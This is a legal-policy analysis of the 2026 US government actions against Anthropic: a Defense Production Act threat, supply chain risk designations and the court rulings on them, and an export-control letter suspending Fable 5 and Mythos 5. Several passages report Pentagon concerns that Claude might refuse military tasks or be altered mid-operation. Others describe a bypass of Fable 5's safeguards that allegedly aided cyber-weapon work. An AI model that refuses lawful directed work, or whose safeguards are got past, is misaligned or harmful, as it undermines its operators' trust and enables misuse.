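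The priority power also excludes "contracts of employment". An order could bind Anthropic, but it probably could not stop Anthropic's engineers from resigning. If the people who know how to retrain a frontier model left, the company could hardly do it well. The government would still have a claim against the company, but it would not get the model it ordered.

#### The comparison with Apple

In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple help it unlock iPhones. In the best-known case, it wanted Apple to write software that would disable the protections on a phone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Rozenshtein considers these cases the closest analogy to forced retraining. In both situations, the government wanted a company's engineers to build something that defeated a safeguard they had designed.

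The FBI relied on a different law, the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other powers. It fills gaps in procedure and does not itself grant a power to make companies produce things. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn turned the government down in one of the cases because it was asking for authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The DPA expressly grants a power to compel, so a government lawyer defending a retraining order would start from a much better position than the FBI's lawyers did.

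The courts also disagreed about Apple. In the San Bernardino case, another magistrate judge ordered the company to write the software. Apple objected, the FBI got into the phone by other means, and the government dropped the matter before an appeals court could rule. The Apple cases therefore do not establish that the government is barred from conscripting engineers. They do show that a judge may consider what Congress decided, and Anthropic could point to the requisition power that Congress let lapse in 1953.

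The FBI's demand was also the narrower of the two. The FBI said it wanted to open particular suspects' phones, whereas a retrained Claude could do many kinds of work for many offices, most of them out of public view.

#### The First Amendment argument

Anthropic could also have argued that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech. Under this argument, training a model resembles editing because it involves thousands of decisions about what the model should say and refuse to say. The government may not make editors publish views they reject, so it may not make Anthropic train Claude to express values the company rejects.

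The main support for this is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws on how social media companies moderate content. The Supreme Court recognized that a platform may be engaged in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, even though algorithms do much of the selecting and arranging. But several justices doubted how far the principle goes. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

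Anthropic has a decent answer to Barrett's question, because its staff decide what Claude should refuse before they train it. It would have more trouble showing that users take Claude's output as Anthropic's speech, the way readers take a newspaper's articles as the paper's speech. An analyst using Claude on a classified network would not think Anthropic was speaking to him about surveillance, and the government would say it was buying a tool, like software for aiming artillery. Rozenshtein calls the question unsettled, which seems fair.

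The free speech argument is much weaker against an order to drop the usage policy. Such an order would leave the model's answers unchanged and govern what customers may do with them, so it looks like a regulation of commerce.

### Biden's use of the act

Before Hegseth, President Biden had applied the DPA to frontier models. Section 4.2 of his October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, used the information power in Title VII to make companies report how they trained their most powerful models, how they protected the weights, and how the models did in red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any model known at the time had used. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the start of the reporting in January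 2024. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025.

Republicans had called the reporting requirement "overreach", echoing a wider complaint on the right about Biden's use of emergency powers. An opinion article in The Hill, for instance, argued that he had misused powers including the DPA, and that Congress meant such delegations for sudden crises rather than long-standing policy problems.

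Hegseth's threat to make Anthropic supply its product for uses it had ruled out was far more coercive than the Biden administration's request for information. Rozenshtein finds it ironic that the threat came from an administration whose party had objected to that request. The critics were arguably consistent, though, because many of them disliked the use of a defense production law to regulate a civilian industry. Hegseth wanted a product for the armed forces, which is closer to what Congress had in mind when it passed the law in 1950.

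Biden's order took a much better form than Hegseth's threat. The order was public, set a numerical threshold, and treated every developer above it alike. Hegseth threatened one company in a meeting and gave it three days to answer.

Biden's order would have both hurt and helped Anthropic in court. After it, developers could not easily argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. But a court could accept that the government may require a company to report what it has made without accepting that the government may tell it what to make.

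### Why the threat might have worked anyway

A company that refuses a DPA order it thinks unlawful, and later loses in court, has committed a crime. Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. Until the judge ruled, the Pentagon could use Claude without limits, and nobody outside could undo what the Pentagon had learned. If an order ever covered the weights, even a quick victory in court might come too late. A delayed ruling would matter least if the order demanded retraining, because retraining takes time.

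A threat without an order is even harder to contest. The company has no legal reasoning or finding to challenge, and a judge may well call a lawsuit premature. Meanwhile, the company has to guess which demand the official has in mind and how a court would interpret statutory language that courts have hardly examined. Baker, who knows the government's side of such conversations, writes that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation". Rozenshtein thinks the uncertainty may have been intentional. If Anthropic believed Hegseth might win in court, it could give in without a case.

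Other developers' choices added to the pressure on Anthropic. By late February, several had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work as well, so Anthropic could not count on the rest of the industry to resist with it.

There is a respectable argument for letting officials bargain this way. A statute that lets the government compel a company also lets it negotiate first, and most people would prefer a negotiated contract to a formal order backed by prison terms. A defense secretary who believes in good faith that he has a power is entitled to mention it. But the bargain then depends mainly on how frightened the company is, and only slightly on what Congress authorized.

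The threat failed. Amodei publicly refused a day before the deadline. Anthropic could probably refuse more easily than most developers because it had many other customers. A small developer that depended on Pentagon contracts might have given in, and the public might never have learned of the threat.

The reason Hegseth did not follow through is less certain. One plausible explanation is that his two threats undercut each other. A DPA order would have required the government to claim that the armed forces badly needed Claude, while a supply chain risk designation requires it to claim that a supplier endangers them. The government could have argued that a valuable product is more dangerous when its maker might withhold it in a war, but a judge would probably still have asked why the Pentagon needed to compel the sale of a product it considered unsafe to buy.

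### The act's expiry and renewal

Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950 but has occasionally let it lapse, including for ten months from October 1990. Another lapse began on September 30, 2025. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a client alert from the law firm Haynes Boone, warned that the loss of priority ratings under Title I would probably have the widest effects on government contractors. The Pentagon and Anthropic began arguing over usage restrictions that fall. If Hegseth had made his threat in October 2025, he would have had no Title I power to invoke.

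Congress revived the act in November 2025. That December, the annual defense law extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The power to compel is not among the few provisions that never expire.

Congress extended the Defense Production Act again, from September 30 to December 11, 2026, in the stopgap law that funds the government into the new fiscal year. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the law 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and the president signed it on September 2. The relevant section, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changes only the expiration date. Congress therefore did not say whether the act's allocation power covers a usage policy or a retrained model, although a defense secretary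 had threatened to use the act against Anthropic about six months earlier.

By then Trump was describing the act as a means of controlling AI as well as obtaining it. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) reported that on September 14, while several developers were asking for more oversight, he posted that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. On September 18, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported his view that the DPA and other existing laws already let the government rein in AI threats. Experts warned that nobody had tested these tools against frontier models. Using the act to restrain a developer would be an even bigger departure from past practice than using it to force one to sell.

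A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would renew the Defense Production Act for longer, to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 on April 15, seven weeks after Hegseth's threat, but as of mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. The main changes that the Congressional Research Service identifies concern financing, minerals, public health and the officials who run the program, and none concerns AI.

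One change that could still matter a good deal to AI developers would let the president use Title I only to address a national emergency that he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Hegseth could not then have relied on a contract dispute alone. Trump would first have had to declare an emergency, or explain how an order to Anthropic addressed one already in force, and a court could have examined the connection. This might not protect developers much, because presidents declare national emergencies easily, but the president would have to name an emergency instead of relying only on his opinion of what national defense needs.

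## The supply chain risk designations and the two court rulings

When Anthropic's deadline passed on February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shut the company out of defense business rather than invoke the Defense Production Act. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it excludes the supplier's products from them. Hegseth had named it three days earlier as the penalty for refusing his contract term. Although a designation leaves the government with less of the product, fear of one can persuade a developer to give what no statute clearly lets an official demand.

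The penalty harms Anthropic mostly by discouraging other companies from doing business with it. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", as agencies and defense contractors stopped doing business with it. Several law firms suggested that contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defense agency.

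A developer that signs to avoid such losses has given compelled access, and other developers can see what a refusal costs.

### The orders of February 27 to March 6

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He told the company to be helpful during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences". He cited no statute for the ban or the threat.

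A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which, read literally, covered work unrelated to defense. Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

Civilian agencies began to comply at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security soon followed, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

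Officials completed the paperwork afterward. On Monday, March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, finished a four-page memo on the risk the company posed. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here".

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products off all Pentagon systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' defense work. The California ruling dates this order to March 5, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, dates it to March 6.

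### Two statutes with different definitions

Hegseth relied on two statutes at once. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a globalized computer industry had left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The comparison below is based on the California ruling and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

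| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| Definition of the risk | "An adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | "Any person" may sabotage an information technology product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
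| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, plus the class of procurement actions the agency may take |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the agency head finds an urgent national security need; then as soon as practicable |
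| Scope | The Pentagon's national security systems and items bought for them | The agency's contracts for covered technology, and subcontracts for its work |
| Route to court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

The older law also requires the secretary to consult procurement officials and to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered. Both laws deal only with excluding a supplier, so they do not address what a secretary may ask for when he uses a designation as leverage, or how the government may use a model it obtains that way.

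A standard contract clause applies exclusion orders under the 2018 act to every subcontractor, and contractors must check a federal website for new orders at least every three months, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The notice to Anthropic was narrower, covering only Pentagon purchases. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an update from the law firm Wiley, found that the government had issued no exclusion order under the act to back up the president's post.

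### The California ruling of August 27

Judge Rita Lin reviewed the two posts and the § 3252 designation. She ruled for Anthropic on every claim but one, though not against every agency it had sued.

#### The four-page memorandum

Michael's memorandum was the government's only written rationale, and he finished it after Trump and Hegseth had announced the result. In it he raised the serious concern that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines.

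Michael thought the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had insisted on limits beyond those in the law, aired the dispute in the press and questioned a use of Claude in a live operation. He wrote that it had also wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that, in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander would reasonably dislike having to make that call.

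But the memorandum was wrong about the technology. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not dispute, that a deployed Claude model is static and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it. Michael repeated the shutdown warning in a court declaration on March 17 but omitted it from a second declaration a week later.

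The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so the danger was not urgent. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the only reason to single the company out.

#### Retaliation

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment, the company had to show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech substantially motivated the punishment. She found that motive in Hegseth's post, which accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", and in Michael's memorandum, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had increased.

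The government replied that it would have done the same to a company that refused the term without saying so publicly. Lin did not accept this. Anthropic had kept the same limits for two years while receiving security clearances and praise, and nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

Another judge could read these events differently. On February 24, two days before Amodei's public statement, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic refused the term. The refusal and the criticism then came together, so it is hard to tell which one led to the punishment.

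#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to give a company notice and hear its answer before it both damages the company's reputation and takes away its right to compete for contracts. Anthropic did not learn the factual case against it until after it had sued.

Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit held that the government must first disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company rebut it, unless there is a particular need for urgency. Lin saw no such urgency in Anthropic's case. She thought advance notice would have helped, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about how Claude works.

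#### The statutory definition and the procedure

Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts by adversaries, and Anthropic had stated its contract position openly. She reasoned that a supplier does not become a potential enemy of the United States by asking questions or being stubborn.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic had even less support. The government conceded that no statute authorized it and argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote.

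The Pentagon also skipped steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable but did not discuss any, and his six identical letters to congressional committees left out the explanation the statute requires. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed. For much the same reasons, she found the designation arbitrary and its stated justification pretextual.

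On a related claim, the judge held that the Pentagon and eight other agencies had no legal authority for their orders cutting off Anthropic. She ruled for five other agencies, including NASA, on that claim because they had taken only interim steps.

#### The separation-of-powers claim

Anthropic's claim closest to *Youngstown*, the steel mill case, failed. Anthropic argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Trump power to order every agency to stop using its products. But it cited procurement statutes only in passing, and under Supreme Court precedent a claim that a president exceeded his statutory authority is not automatically a constitutional claim. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown the president clearly lacked background constitutional authority for the order.

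Her ruling therefore bars agencies from carrying out Trump's order on the grounds that the order was retaliatory and came without notice. It does not decide whether a president may tell the whole government to drop a supplier for some other reason, perhaps in a more carefully worded order.

Lin set aside Hegseth's directive and the § 3252 designation and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the measures. She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic or to keep using Claude.

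### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

Anthropic challenged the § 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit on March 9, the same day it sued in California (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The D.C. Circuit case went badly for the company from the start.

On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. According to MeriTalk, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The judges agreed to speed up the case and heard it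 on May 19.

Meanwhile, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider the designation. The Pentagon formally refused on June 3, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination*. Anthropic filed a second petition, and the court combined it with the first.

#### The majority

The court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it.

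Katsas looked closely at how Anthropic trains Claude. The company disables some tasks, such as making biological weapons, and trains the model to follow a written constitution of principles. Amodei has described this as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A military buyer could take those words to mean that Claude might decline an order.

The D.C. Circuit then pointed to occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. It also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model "would perform as needed and intended". The majority concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 act covers.

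It also rejected the constitutional claims. On due process, it held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given the company a fair chance to contest them. On speech, it held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favored more regulation of AI.

Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and gave them little weight. In her account, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix them. The dispute over the military operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive raised a question with a software vendor. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.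 These details weaken the majority's evidence considerably, although a commander might still wonder what would follow if Anthropic raised another question.

#### The dissent and the breadth of the statute

Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the act's definition of a supply chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the earlier May hearing, she called the designation a "spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence that Anthropic had acted maliciously.

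The text of the definition supports arguments on both sides. It covers "any person", so the Pentagon did not need to show that Anthropic was an enemy. It also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and a company that trains a model to refuse a task has arguably done that. But this phrase comes at the end of a list, after sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. Courts often read a general phrase in that position as covering only things like those before it, and a refusal that the supplier openly discloses is not much like sabotage.

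In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

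Their concern seems justified, because every leading developer trains refusals into its models. OpenAI's own safety software even gives it more technical control over what it supplies to the Pentagon than Anthropic had. If built-in limits are enough to create a risk, an agency head could probably make a case against any AI supplier. The main protection left would be the required finding that milder measures are not reasonably available, which is weak if courts readily accept the agency's word.

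### How far judges should defer on national security

The two courts differed most in how far they trusted the Pentagon's judgment. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference, but quoted the Supreme Court's warning that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". The D.C. Circuit majority thought that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. It concluded that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

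Judges have good reasons to defer to the Pentagon. They know little about running a war, and if they wrongly force it to rely on a supplier, soldiers may suffer for the mistake. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, made this argument against Lin's ruling. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he agreed with her that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

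Courts have most reason to defer to officials on predictions, such as whether Claude might refuse a task in combat. They have less reason to defer on what officials did and why, because judges don't need military expertise to tell whether a secretary considered milder measures or whether his subordinate misunderstood how the product works.

### Could Anthropic be both a danger and indispensable?

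A common objection is that the government contradicted itself by threatening to compel Anthropic's services and then declaring the company a risk. Lin added that Michael was still pursuing a deal after the designation. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it, according to news reports Lin cited.

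The two claims are compatible in principle, because dependence on a product makes its withdrawal more dangerous. A phase-out also makes sense for software that is hard to replace, since removing it overnight could be dangerous. An early analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that the designation went beyond the statute but granted that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability.

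The objection is much stronger against the claim that Anthropic might commit sabotage. An official who feared sabotage would be unlikely to leave the company's software running for up to 180 days or offer the company a new contract. The long phase-out also makes it harder to see why the Pentagon could not give notice first. Under § 4713, it could postpone notice only for an urgent national security need, and waiting a few days for Anthropic's reply would have added little time to a six-month phase-out.

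The government's conduct is easier to explain as frustration with a useful supplier that did not fully comply. That explanation supports buying elsewhere, but it gives much less support to calling the supplier an adversary, as § 3252 requires. It also makes the retaliation claim more plausible.

### What remains in force

Both rulings can stand because they concern different government actions. The 2018 act bars courts other than the D.C. Circuit from reviewing an exclusion under § 4713, so Lin could not rule on it. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on the § 3252 designation. Because only § 3252 requires an adversary, § 4713 can cover a company that § 3252 does not.

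The constitutional holdings are harder to reconcile. Lin found retaliation and a denial of due process in that week's events, while the D.C. Circuit found neither. The rulings differ partly because Lin was judging a government-wide ban and an attempted boycott by private companies, while the D.C. Circuit was judging one department's control over its own supply chain. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Neither court binds the other, since appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit.

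For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' defense work. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and contractors may use it in their other business. Some contractors may still drop it out of caution, which could produce some of the boycott that Lin struck down. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely.

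The outcomes of both cases may change on appeal. The government appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, and both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was also expected to appeal her August ruling.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues in the petition that Hegseth did not give the advance notice Congress required. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk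 Ban*, Anthropic warned that US companies would risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the full court declines and the Ninth Circuit upholds Lin's ruling, two appeals courts will disagree about whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its speech or for refusing a contract term, and the Supreme Court may have to decide.

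## The export-control letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic was still challenging the Pentagon's blacklisting in two courts when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter on June 12, 2026. The letter required an export license before any foreign national could receive Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer in the world. The controls lasted 18 days.

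Hegseth had wanted Claude for the Pentagon's own use, while Lutnick wanted to decide who else could have a model. Export law let him do that privately and immediately, but it mostly concerns things that someone sends or hands over, and a customer who types a question to Fable 5 never receives a copy of the model.

### What the letter required

Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

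Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. News Times (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a license to export or transfer either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, along with organizations not incorporated in the United States. The letter therefore covered, for example, a Canadian programmer on a work visa in Chicago, as well as some of Anthropic's own researchers.

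Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and he set no end date. They would stay in force until his department revised or withdrew them, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that the letter also warned of criminal penalties. The controls applied only to foreign people and places, so they did not limit how US agencies could use the models.

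Anthropic shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Billing addresses would not have helped much, since foreign nationals living in the United States can have American ones. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

The sentence that News Times quotes covers exports and transfers but does not mention access. In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving customers and argued that answering a question exports nothing. That would have been reckless, because prison was possible and there was no time to ask a judge. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order as suspending "all access" by foreign nationals, and the company acted on that reading.

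Allied governments lost access to the models along with everyone else. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, was still evaluating them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that users in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. A week earlier, the White House had issued a national security memorandum insisting that no company be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then made Anthropic cut off allies in the way the memorandum said no vendor should be able to cut off the United States.

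### Two accounts of the danger

The episode began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the problem with senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", and officials reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort.

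Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company doubted that any developer could make a model's safeguards perfect, and argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Anthropic also complained that officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum, shared no technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate.

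The two sides contradict each other on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem, and no public record settles the question. The published evidence favors Anthropic on the technical argument. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon research at Anthropic's request, concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity". More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift them.

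The government may have had unpublished reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would be a much better reason for acting quickly, but the report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

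Hoefer also identifies a disagreement about the standard for restricting a model. Anthropic in effect asked whether Fable 5 let an attacker do more than other available tools already did. A government could instead restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if other available tools have it too. Hoefer thinks critics underrate that approach, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late. The approach is also easier to administer, since officials don't have to track what every other model can do.

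That defense doesn't fit what officials did, though it is respectable. If the ability alone justified control, the government should also have controlled other models with similar abilities, but Rozenshtein reports that it had no plans to do so. Lutnick did not explain which standard he was using, so other developers could not tell whether their models would be next.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

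The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the president to regulate exports of goods, software and technology for national security and foreign policy reasons. The president acts mainly through the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items that any exporter can check.

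An "is informed" letter bypasses that list, and BIS can keep it private. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Secrecy helps because a public proposal would give those buyers time to stock up. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* said that the use of a letter was not new but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. It covered every foreigner, while earlier letters dealt with specific customers.

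Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or end user. It applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes, the letter restricted people from every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use. The government's best answer is probably that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account under a false name from anywhere, so the risk of diversion exists everywhere. But this reasoning would apply to almost any product sold online, so the limit to certain countries would mean very little.

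The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), comes from the 2018 act. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and it expressly mentions telling a person that a license is required. It suits a frontier model much better, but § 4817 also provides for a process, with several agencies and public notice, to decide which technologies qualify. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also asked what evidence supported the finding, whether other models had the same abilities and who would decide when to restore access.

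Kessler said in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters.

His answer works better for § 744.22 than for § 4817. The regulation permits a quick letter but only for certain countries and uses, while the statute covers any emerging technology but calls for a slower process first. By citing both, Lutnick seems to have combined the regulation's speed with the statute's breadth, and probably neither one alone would support everything the letter did.

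### Deemed exports and the meaning of "release"

Even a valid license requirement applies only to exports. Under the regulations, these include sending an item out of the country and "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats a deemed export as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a company in Ohio gives a visiting German engineer the plans for a controlled machine, then even if the plans never leave Ohio, the company has exported them to Germany.

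A release has to reveal the technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily reveal the technology, and neither does having only potential access to it. Our German engineer could watch the machine run for a few minutes without learning how to build one.

Whether Lutnick's letter was lawful therefore depends on what a user of Fable 5 receives.

### Model weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

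The government's easiest case is the weights, which Rozenshtein describes as the technology itself. Sending them to a server in another country would be an export, and giving a foreign employee in California access to them would probably be a deemed export.

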